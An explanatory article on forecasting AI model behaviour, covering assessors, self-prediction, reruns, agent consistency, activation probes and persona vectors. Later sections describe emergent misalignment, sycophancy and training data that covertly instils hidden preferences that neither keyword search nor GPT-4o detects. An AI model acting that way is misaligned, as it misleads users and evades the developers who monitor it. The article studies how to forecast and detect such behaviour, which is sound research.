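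On familiar tasks, the demand ratings look far better than the best assessors in PredictaBoard, but much of the difference probably comes from the questions. PredictaBoard's questions all came from one exam, while Zhou and colleagues mixed 63 tasks of very different difficulty, and even the simple embeddings reached 0.81. Using the model's past success rate on each task as the forecast for every question in it would also beat 0.5. The ratings' real advantage is on unfamiliar questions, where they lose some accuracy but the embeddings become useless. Training on the ratings also took far less computation, at four seconds per model on a laptop processor compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the Llama assessor.

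A forecast with an AUROC above 0.8 can still be only modestly better than the naive forecast. Zhou and colleagues published the number of familiar questions at each level of forecast probability. Because their forecasts are well calibrated, we can use these counts to estimate how often the forecasts would be right.

| | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Right by always predicting success | 71% | 84% |
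| Right by predicting the likelier result | about 83% | about 86% |
| Skill | about 0.4 | about 0.2 |

For o1, the assessor rarely rates failure as more likely than success, so its yes-or-no predictions are hardly better than always predicting success. It is more useful for deciding which questions to refuse. It gave 55% of the questions at least a 90% chance of success, and o1 got about 95% of those right.

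Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the method, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which isn't the share of correct predictions.

The drop on new benchmarks was largest for models that reason at length before they answer. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their questions covered too few combinations of demands and that too few were hard enough for the best models. They expect more varied questions to restore the accuracy but haven't yet shown this.

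The problem is likely to be worse with current models. In 2026, the ADeLe Team acknowledged that much more powerful models and agents had appeared since it developed the scales. If a new model answers nearly all the questions correctly, its assessor will have few failures to learn from. The scales would then need harder questions to show where that model fails.

### Can a model forecast its own success?

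A developer can also ask the model whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The study excluded hidden reasoning, because a model could use it to solve the task before giving its estimate. The test therefore differs from asking an agent how confident it is in work it has already done.

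Most of the models were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones tended to be less overconfident and have a higher AUROC. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend, although several had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models.

A forecast can beat chance on AUROC and still do worse than the naive forecast on Brier score. Suppose a model solves half of all tasks. It predicts a 95% chance of success on half the tasks and solves 60% of them, and it predicts an 85% chance on the rest and solves 40% of them. Its AUROC is 0.6, but its Brier score is 0.40, while the naive forecast of 50% for every task would score 0.25. A developer could use past results to replace the 95% with 60% and the 85% with 40%. That would reduce the Brier score to 0.24, only 4% better than the naive forecast.

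Training can help language models forecast their own success, though perhaps only on familiar kinds of task. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which researchers trained models to forecast whether they would answer a question correctly. The forecasts were satisfactory, but the models struggled with new kinds of task. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite work from 2024 on more than 100 tasks, in which an external assessor forecast success better than the models' own confidence did.

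### Can a model foresee its own words?

Predicting what an answer will say is a separate ability from predicting whether it will be right, since a model could predict its answer word for word without giving any sign that the answer was wrong. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested the ability to predict content in *Me, Myself, and π*. They gave models open-ended writing requests and asked each to name a particular word, such as the third, of the reply it would give. The temperature was zero, and the models had to respond immediately so that they couldn't write out the reply and count the words.

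Ten models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, gave exactly the right word in 38% to 60% of cases, which falls far short of forecasting a whole reply.

Some of this success requires no self-knowledge, because many replies begin in similar ways. The researchers therefore also had the models predict one another. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and chance would produce a lead this large only about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). But this result combines four tests, two of which don't involve forecasting. In one, the model had to recognise which version of a request had produced a text, and in the other it had to guess a secret word from clues it had written earlier. So the evidence that models are better at forecasting their own words is weaker than the combined result suggests. The researchers also didn't compare the models with a simple rule,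 such as always naming the most common word in that position.

Naphade and colleagues also looked at how a model could acquire this ability. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to begin its replies to 500 questions with words chosen at random from a list of 50. They then asked it to forecast the first or second word of its reply, which it had not been trained to do. Its forecasts became more accurate, so training a model to give certain replies can also improve its forecasts of those replies.

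The fourth test concerned decisions instead of words. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 750 ethical dilemmas with two options each, and kept the 196 on which a panel of three language models strongly disagreed. They had each model they were testing reason through a dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options. They also asked it to forecast those probabilities without reasoning, and compared the forecast with a naive alternative, the probabilities it gave when it simply answered at once. The measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

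D = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the average probability of an option after reasoning, q is the forecast, and the sum covers both options. D is zero for a perfect forecast. GPT-5.2's forecasts had a much lower average error than its immediate answers. The researchers take this as proof that the model has access to its later decision.

A simpler explanation for the improvement is that asking the model to predict its own reasoning may just make its answers less extreme. Suppose the model would settle on 60% for one option after reasoning, but gives it 95% when it answers at once. The immediate answer has an error of 0.56. A forecast of 50% for each option uses no information about the model, yet its error is only 0.02. A comparison with a constant 50% forecast would show how much of the improvement comes from less extreme answers.

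## What does rerunning or altering a system reveal about its next output?

To check how well language models predicted their own decisions about ethical dilemmas, researchers had each model make every decision ten times. A copy of a language model consists of exactly the same numbers as the original, so researchers can rerun the system itself. Meteorologists can rerun only a computer model that approximates the atmosphere.

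The owner of an AI system can start many copies from the same point, reset them and run them again. They can also delete one sentence from a request and leave everything else unchanged, which a political scientist can't do with a speech in a past election. If the answer then changes much more often than it does between identical runs, the sentence influenced the answer.

### What ten runs show

Suppose an airline sends its chatbot the same question about bereavement discounts ten times, and nine replies tell the customer to apply before travelling. This suggests a 90% chance that the next reply will say the same, but with only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability is about 56% to 99.7%. If 90 replies out of 100 agreed, the interval would be 82% to 95%. Even ten matching replies out of ten leave some doubt, because an answer with a probability of 74% will appear ten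 times in a row about 5% of the time.

A forecaster estimating whether a customer's reply will recur should leave that reply out of the count. For example, nine of ten runs, including the customer's, might give the same answer. If the customer got the common answer, eight of the other nine runs agree with it, which suggests an 89% chance that it will recur. If the customer got the different answer, none of the other runs agree with it, though counting the reply itself would have suggested a 10% chance.

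Agreement between runs doesn't show that the answer is right. If the airline lets customers apply after travelling, the chatbot is wrong nine times out of ten. Disagreement is more informative, since at most one of several contradictory answers can be correct. Rabanser and colleagues report that in 2024 ten journalists asked New York City's chatbot for businesses the same question and got different, incorrect answers. The city could have found the problem by asking the question a few times.

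### Why replies differ when the randomness is off

Replies can differ even at temperature zero, partly because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the calculations that produce a token don't normally depend on which part of the chip finishes first. When the company repeated one such calculation 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit. So reruns don't differ for the reason many engineers gave, which was that chips do thousands of calculations at once and might add up the results in whatever order they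 finish.

The variation comes from how many other people are using the service at that moment. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software divides up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which affects the rounding. The server would produce exactly the same outputs if it received all the same requests together again, but no single user can arrange that.

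The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and every later token then depends on the one chosen. Thinking Machines Lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

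Predicting that the model would place Feynman's birth in New York would have been right every time, but the most common reply appeared only 78 times, so a forecast of the exact text would have been right at most 7.8% of the time.

### Is exact replay practical?

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

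Other developers adopted the idea within weeks. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how LMSYS built it into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. But *LLM-42* (2026) reported in January that a single request requiring exact repeatability could force a whole batch onto the slower software and cut a server's output by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why operators were using the feature mainly for debugging and verification.

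The slowdown from making outputs repeatable has since shrunk. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast software and pads every batch to a fixed shape, because most of that software gives a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few settings that depend on the batch. With two open models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes.

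Those modes are also less exact than their name suggests. *Vosti* (2026) tested the modes in SGLang and vLLM, another popular program, while varying the batch size, how the server split up long prompts and whether it reused earlier work, and found mismatches in both. *Vosti* proposes a stricter standard that requires the model's scores for every possible token to be identical in every run. If a system meets this standard and the operator saves the state of the random number generator, replay works at any temperature.

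An organisation that runs its own model can replay a reply exactly at little extra cost if it keeps the same hardware and software versions. People who use a commercial chatbot depend on the company to offer this.

Exact replay also lets the airline forecast with certainty only the reply to the same request with the same random state. If the saved run gave an answer that appears in only 10% of runs, replaying it would never show the airline that the answer is unusual, and a customer who words the question slightly differently may well get the common answer. To forecast what the next customer will read, the airline still needs runs with different random states and wordings.

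### How repeatable are agents?

An agent may take dozens of steps, and two runs can diverge at any of them. In the February 2026 version of their study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. The agents did the 26 airline tasks from the customer-service test τ-bench and 165 GAIA tasks, which require searching the web and working with files. Each agent attempted each task five times.

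The study defines consistency as similar behaviour under identical conditions and measures it for outcomes, actions and resources. An agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

C = 1 − σ²/[p(1 − p)]

p is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and σ² is the sample variance of the results, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The fraction is set to 0 if all five runs agree and otherwise equals 5/4, so a task solved four times out of five gets the same score as one solved twice. In effect, the formula counts the tasks on which every run ended the same way.

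Outcome consistency was low for all the models, which matters to anyone who relies on repeated success. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but will succeed in all five only 33% of the time.

The agents repeated the kinds of action they took more consistently than the order in which they took them. An agent that processes purchases might check the stock before charging the customer's card in one run, and charge the card first in the next. Both runs can succeed, but if the system crashes halfway through, only the second can leave a customer charged for something that isn't in stock. A forecast of the outcome alone would miss this difference. The agents' use of tokens and computing time also varied widely, especially on GAIA, so the bill for a single run is hard to predict.

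Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, and were sometimes less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

The study defines predictability as whether the confidence an agent states after a task indicates if it succeeded. On the airline tasks, all the agents were severely overconfident. For most, discarding the lowest-confidence attempts improved accuracy no more than discarding attempts at random would have. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did modestly better. On GAIA, most agents' confidence ratings helped separate successes from failures.

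The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task five times, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rerunning a request word for word can therefore overstate how reliable an agent will be when the next user words it differently. Most agents coped well, however, when the researchers introduced faults, such as timeouts, into 20% of their tool calls.

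These results are imperfect measurements of the models. The newest ones date from December 2025. Models that reason before answering ran at their default temperature, so ordinary sampling explains some of their variation. GAIA tasks also use the live web, where pages can change between runs.

### Do the same failures happen again?

Reruns can show whether a system's failures depend on the input. The imaginary invoice readers Steady and Dicey both fail on 10% of invoices. If their owner reruns the failures, Steady will fail on all of them again, while Dicey will get 90% of them right.

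Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, make this distinction for real models by splitting their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

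The measure has a simple meaning for pass-or-fail tests. If a system passes a test with probability q, its error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). Over many tests, the error-incoherence is

Σ q(1 − q) / Σ (1 − q)

This is the chance that a failed test would succeed on a rerun, so it is 0 for Steady and 0.9 for Dicey.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 runs each. On the exam questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance in the exam results comes from altered inputs.

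The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could alone explain this, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones. A forecaster who looks only at the request should therefore expect to do worse on long tasks, because more of the failures there are due to chance.

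Averaging several answers reduces the error caused by variation between them. For o4-mini on a science exam, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, so an average of ten had about a tenth of the variance of a single answer. The bias stayed the same.

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Critics object that a ratio doesn't show how often a model fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would be 99.9% incoherent but hardly ever wrong, while a broken program that always printed the same wrong answer would be perfectly coherent. Critics also find the word "incoherent" misleading, since most people would apply it to an agent that lost track of its goal halfway through a task, which the ratio doesn't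 measure. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

The ratio also reveals little about goals. A small model may give the same wrong answer every time because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, and a good poker player bluffs at random to win. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't detect a hidden aim, because it requires a known right answer.

Critics also thought the paper overstated its finding about model size. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, and the trend reversed only on the hardest questions, where the results were very noisy. In their summary, the researchers themselves now describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

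These objections seriously weaken the prediction about industrial accidents. They weaken the finding about long tasks much less, because someone who wants to know whether a failure will recur needs this ratio, whatever it is called.

### Predicting reruns from one transcript

Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, which is too expensive for every request. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, do the reruns once, as training data for a model they call a Behavior Forecaster. It reads the transcript of a single run, including the reasoning, and predicts how likely the answer is to recur or which parts of the prompt mattered. They build it in three steps:

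1. Run the target model ten times on each of several thousand prompts and record the answers.
2. To find out which parts of a prompt matter, remove one part, such as a piece of evidence, and run the model ten more times. Repeat this for each part.
3. Train a copy of the target model to predict these results from one transcript of the original prompt.

The importance of a part of the prompt is the relative drop in how often the answer appears when that part is removed. If 90% of the runs gave the answer with the full prompt and 30% gave it without one piece of evidence, that piece scores (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67.

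The target models were OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B, two small models that reason before they answer. Both judged whether evidence from Wikipedia supported a claim and solved logic puzzles, and OLMo also did maths word problems. For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same transcripts and forecast the same results without special training. The table shows the rank correlation between forecasts and results, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is what guessing would give.

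| Target model and question | Behavior Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: will the answer recur? | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| OLMo: which parts mattered? | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Qwen: will the answer recur? | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Qwen: which parts mattered? | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The trained forecasters were the most accurate in all four comparisons and needed less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power. For OLMo, however, the lead on recurring answers came mostly from the logic puzzles, where the forecaster scored 0.63, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.07 for Claude. Claude scored slightly higher than the forecaster on the Wikipedia claims, at 0.61 against 0.58. None of them scored above 0.14 on the word problems.

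Being the model that wrote the transcripts isn't enough to make these forecasts. Without training for this task, OLMo scored at most 0.16 when predicting from its own transcripts whether the answer would recur, and at most 0.23 when predicting which parts of the transcript mattered.

Levy and colleagues also trained forecasters that couldn't see the reasoning. The score for recurring answers fell from 0.57 to 0.32, so the reasoning helps a lot in predicting whether an answer will recur. The score for which parts mattered fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the prompt and the answer were enough to predict this almost as well.

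The forecasters do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. When the researchers trained one on two of the three kinds and tested it on the third, its scores for recurring answers were between 0.01 and 0.24. Brief training on the third kind raised them to between 0.19 and 0.54. A company would therefore need reruns of the kinds of request its own customers send, and would also have to check the forecasts' calibration, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

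With those precautions, a company could use a Behavior Forecaster to hold back answers that would probably change on a second attempt. This check would not catch mistakes the model makes every time.

### When the only sure forecast is to run the system

A Behavior Forecaster replaces the reruns but not the first run. Some processes have a shortcut that makes even the first run unnecessary. The formula n(n + 1)/2, for example, gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n without adding them one by one. For other processes, the only way to learn the result is to carry out every step, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Cryptographers try to design scrambling functions with this property, so that nobody can find the result of applying one a million times without doing it a million times.

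If a model's exact reply is irreducible in this sense, the only sure way to forecast it is to run a copy, which takes as much computation as the reply itself. Coarser facts about the reply may still be easier to forecast. For example, an assessor can forecast success from the question alone, although it makes mistakes. Speculative decoding is a partial shortcut to the text itself. A small model guesses the next few tokens and a large one checks them all together, which saves time because many of the guesses are right, but the large model still has to run to find out which ones.

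With a chatbot, running the system first often removes the need to forecast its output. The airline can generate a reply, have an employee check it and then send that same text.

This is much harder with an agent, because each action depends on the result of the previous one. Suppose the airline tests a copy of its rebooking agent before letting the real one act. The copy finds a seat on the 6 p.m. flight and books it in a test database. Two minutes later, another passenger buys the real seat. The real agent then gets a different search result and offers the customer a flight the next morning. Even with an exact copy of the model, the airline would also have had to predict the other passenger's purchase.

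Hägele and colleagues note that averaging over several attempts is impractical for agents that act in the world, because the world typically can't be reset to its earlier state. An airline, for example, can't cancel a customer's real ticket 30 times to see how often its agent does it correctly.

Developers can reproduce a system's behaviour only as far as they can copy or imitate its surroundings, as OpenAI did when it had a second model simulate the responses of a coding agent's tools. This is easiest when the surroundings are small and closed. A coding agent that works on a saved copy of some files, without internet access, will do the same thing again if its developers also keep the software and the random state the same. Once the agent starts working on files that other people are editing, the replay no longer shows what it will do.

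## What can be forecast from a model's internal state?

A language model does a lot of computation while processing a question, and the internal results can help forecast its answer before it starts writing. Anyone with the model's parameters can record these results with almost no extra computation, because the model has to process the question anyway. An assessor given only the question can't use them, and rerunning the model requires generating a full reply each time.

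### How a probe turns activations into a forecast

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token at each one. The activations at the last token of a question can reflect all the text before it, so researchers often read them there, just before the model starts its reply.

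Nobody can look at 2,560 numbers and see whether the answer will be right. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers, with weights chosen to make that forecast. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest kinds. They have a model answer thousands of questions and record its activations for each. They then average the activations separately for the questions it got right and those it got wrong. The direction from one average to the other is

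w = μ_right − μ_wrong

and a new question with activations h gets the score

score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages and |w| is the length of w. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A positive score means the activations are closer to those for questions the model got right.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (4, 1) for questions it gets right and (1, 5) for questions it gets wrong. Then w is (3, −4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A new question with activations (5, 2) scores (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2.3, so the answer will probably be right. A question with activations (2, 4) scores −1.1, so the answer will probably be wrong.

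These scores rank questions but aren't probabilities. To get probabilities, a forecaster would have to compare the scores with the model's results on further questions.

### Does the probe work on other kinds of question?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the probes on other subjects. They compared the probes with assessors trained on the same trivia and with the confidence the models stated when asked. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models.

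| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessors did slightly better than the probe on trivia, but the probe beat both alternatives in 22 of 24 comparisons on the next four subjects. The activations therefore contain information about the model's own abilities that the assessors couldn't get from the question. The probes needed only about 160 trivia questions for a robust result, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of almost 50,000.

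None of the methods could forecast success on the word problems, and training the probes on more trivia questions didn't help. Probes trained on one kind of question usually worked reasonably well on that kind, but probes trained on different narrow subjects found mostly unrelated directions. Some had apparently learned cues specific to one set of questions. An airline therefore couldn't assume that a probe trained on questions about baggage rules would work on fare calculations.

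The probe also seems to measure something like confidence, which can be misplaced. Its scores were usually very low when models replied "I don't know". But one of the highest scores was for a wrong answer from Mistral 7B, which gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

### What happens when the model reasons at length?

A probe trained on maths can forecast a model's success in maths. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on maths and programming tasks. One of their models, GPT-OSS-20B, has three settings for how long it reasons before answering. They had it answer each maths question five times and counted a success if its most common answer was right. For comparison, they trained a forecaster whose only input was which words the question contained.

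| Reasoning | Success rate | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, neural-network probe | AUROC, words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As the model reasoned for longer, it got more questions right, but the linear probe's predictions got worse. At the highest reasoning setting, a small neural network recovered most of the probe's lost performance, so the activations still contained the information in a form that a weighted sum couldn't extract. But when the researchers forecast the model's success rate on competition problems at that setting, the neural network did much worse than the linear probe, with a rank correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.40, so developers can't count on it to recover the loss. Some of the loss may also be unavoidable, since Hägele and colleagues found that errors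 become more random as models reason for longer.

Those competition problems also have difficulty ratings based on school students' results. Linear probes on the model's activations could forecast these ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but could forecast the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them, so the length of its reasoning is a poor predictor of failure.

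Imperfect forecasts can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to decide which of five models or settings should answer each question. They picked the option with the highest p − λc, where p is the forecast probability of success, c is the relative cost and λ is how much the operator cares about cost. On one maths test, this method matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On GSM8K, it picked a cheap model that was as accurate as the expensive one, but always using that cheap model would have saved as much without any forecasts.

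### Is the probe only recognising hard questions?

A probe might succeed only because hard questions produce different activations from easy ones. Someone who can already see that a question is hard would then learn little from the probe.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested a probe on 444 programming tasks, of which Qwen3-4B solved 40% at the first attempt. The probe used only the activations at the end of the task description to predict whether the model's code would be correct, and it had an AUROC of 0.88. A forecast based on the description's length scored 0.66. When Di Cicco removed everything in the activations that length could explain linearly, the probe still scored 0.84.

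But length is an easy baseline to beat. On tasks from the same collection, Lugoloobi and colleagues' word-based forecaster had an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, against 0.91 for their probe. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the word-based forecaster did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. Di Cicco didn't compare the 0.88 with results from a word-based forecaster or from the tasks' ratings as easy, medium or hard, so visible difficulty may explain much of it.

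A stricter test compares a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, so that difficulty is identical. A probe that reads the model's activations before the first token can't tell the two attempts apart, because both start from the same activations. At best, it can forecast how often the model gets that question right. To distinguish the attempts, a probe has to read the activations after the model has begun to reason.

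*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a probe on Ouro-RLTT, a small model with 2.6 billion parameters, as it solved logic puzzles. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning in attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer. It initially appeared to forecast much better than a method based on the model's token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.52.

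Kirin then tested 1,164 new puzzles and gave the competing forecast some facts about each puzzle, such as how many steps its proof needed. That forecast had an AUROC of 0.68, the same as the probe. Combining the two raised it to 0.73, but the improvement could be due to chance.

Puzzle difficulty explained only part of the probe's success. In 73 pairs of attempts at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right attempt higher 74% of the time (95% confidence interval 64% to 83%). A simple program that used only the words in the same 48 tokens did so 75% of the time. Both seem mainly to have picked out attempts in which the model would settle on a wrong answer early. On maths word problems, the probe was right for 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing. For this model at least, a forecaster could have learned little more from the activations than from the puzzle and the visible reasoning.

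### Forecasting what a model will do

Probes can also forecast behaviour, such as whether a model will refuse a request or side with a user who is in the wrong. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, tested this on four open reasoning models and six kinds of behaviour. They stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and had it finish the reply ten times to estimate how likely the behaviour was from that point. They trained a probe to forecast this probability from the activations at the end of the sentence.

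The probe correctly forecast whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the behaviour. Refusals were the easiest to forecast. For behaviour in free-form replies, the forecast probabilities were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points. Some of that error comes from the measurement, because an estimate from ten runs can have a standard error of up to 16 points.

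The small number of runs also weakens one of the study's striking examples. The model complied with a request 70% of the time when its reply began "Okay, so I need to", compared with 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". With only ten runs for each opening, chance could easily produce that gap.

A probe trained only on finished answers was much worse at forecasting the behaviour from the reasoning. It had learned to recognise behaviour already present in the text, and the activations that indicate this are apparently different from those that precede the behaviour. Developers with a good flattery detector therefore can't assume that it will also forecast flattery.

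Kortukov and colleagues also used the forecasts to steer the models' behaviour. They had a model write several versions of its next sentence and kept the one that the probe rated most likely to lead to the behaviour they wanted. This shifted the models' behaviour with almost no loss of quality.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A model's activations sometimes reveal part of the text it is about to write. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features, the researchers found active features for "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit", at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

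When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, so the internal choice had shaped the whole line. When the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

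An ordinary probe shows that certain activations and outcomes occur together, but both might have a common cause, such as a hard question. In this experiment, changing the activations changed the output as predicted, which shows that the activations are part of the cause. By contrast, when Kirin pushed Ouro's activations in directions derived from probes for good answers, the model's answers did not improve.

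Claude's parameters aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiment. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues looked for the same effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the activations at a single token at the end of a new line. In one case, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words like "light". Except in the models that rhymed worst, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

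These forecasts cover one word, or only its sound, not the rest of the line. Rhymes are also unusually easy to study, because researchers know in advance where the planned word will appear and what it must sound like. They have no such information when forecasting which file an agent will delete.

### How training data will change a model's behaviour

Activations can also inform aggregate forecasts. Developers often train an existing model further on new data, and a narrow flaw in that data can have broad effects. Models trained on insecure code or bad medical advice, for example, start to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. Developers would like to forecast this before training.

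Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. Researchers calculate them in much the same way as the probe for right answers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a version in which the model processes the same 30 questions under each of five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts.

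To forecast the effect of a training example, researchers compare the answer in the data with the one the model would give anyway:

d = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x is the question, y is the answer in the data, y′ is the model's own answer, and a stands for the activations. If the training answer scores 3 for sycophancy and the model's own answer scores 1, then d is 2, and the example should make the model more sycophantic. If both score 3, then d is 0, and the example should not make the model more sycophantic. A high average d over all the examples suggests that training on them will shift the model's behaviour.

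*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on two models and four sets of training data, each half harmless and half flawed. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model made the trait much weaker, while training on only the highest-scoring examples made it stronger. This is good evidence that the measure identifies the examples responsible for the trait, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast how often the trained model will misbehave.

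Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast such a rate in *From Data to Behavior*. They averaged the model's activations over the training data, then added a multiple of that average to its activations while it answered test questions. This made the model behave somewhat as if it had already been trained on that data. They used data known to give models odd preferences, such as a favourite animal that the text never mentions. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite. The last two columns give the multiplicative error.

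| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | 24 | 22 |

The forecasts for the first two items were close. For Reagan, the method got the direction right but did not predict that the change would be nearly total. It got the direction wrong for New York. Training on ordinary data also made the model stop naming New York, so the method had missed an effect of the training itself.

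Even the good forecasts are less convincing than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result. Someone making a real forecast wouldn't know which multiple to choose, and the forecast can depend heavily on it. In one test with Reagan, the forecast was 15.6% with a multiple of 1, 17.6% with 2 and 0% with 3.

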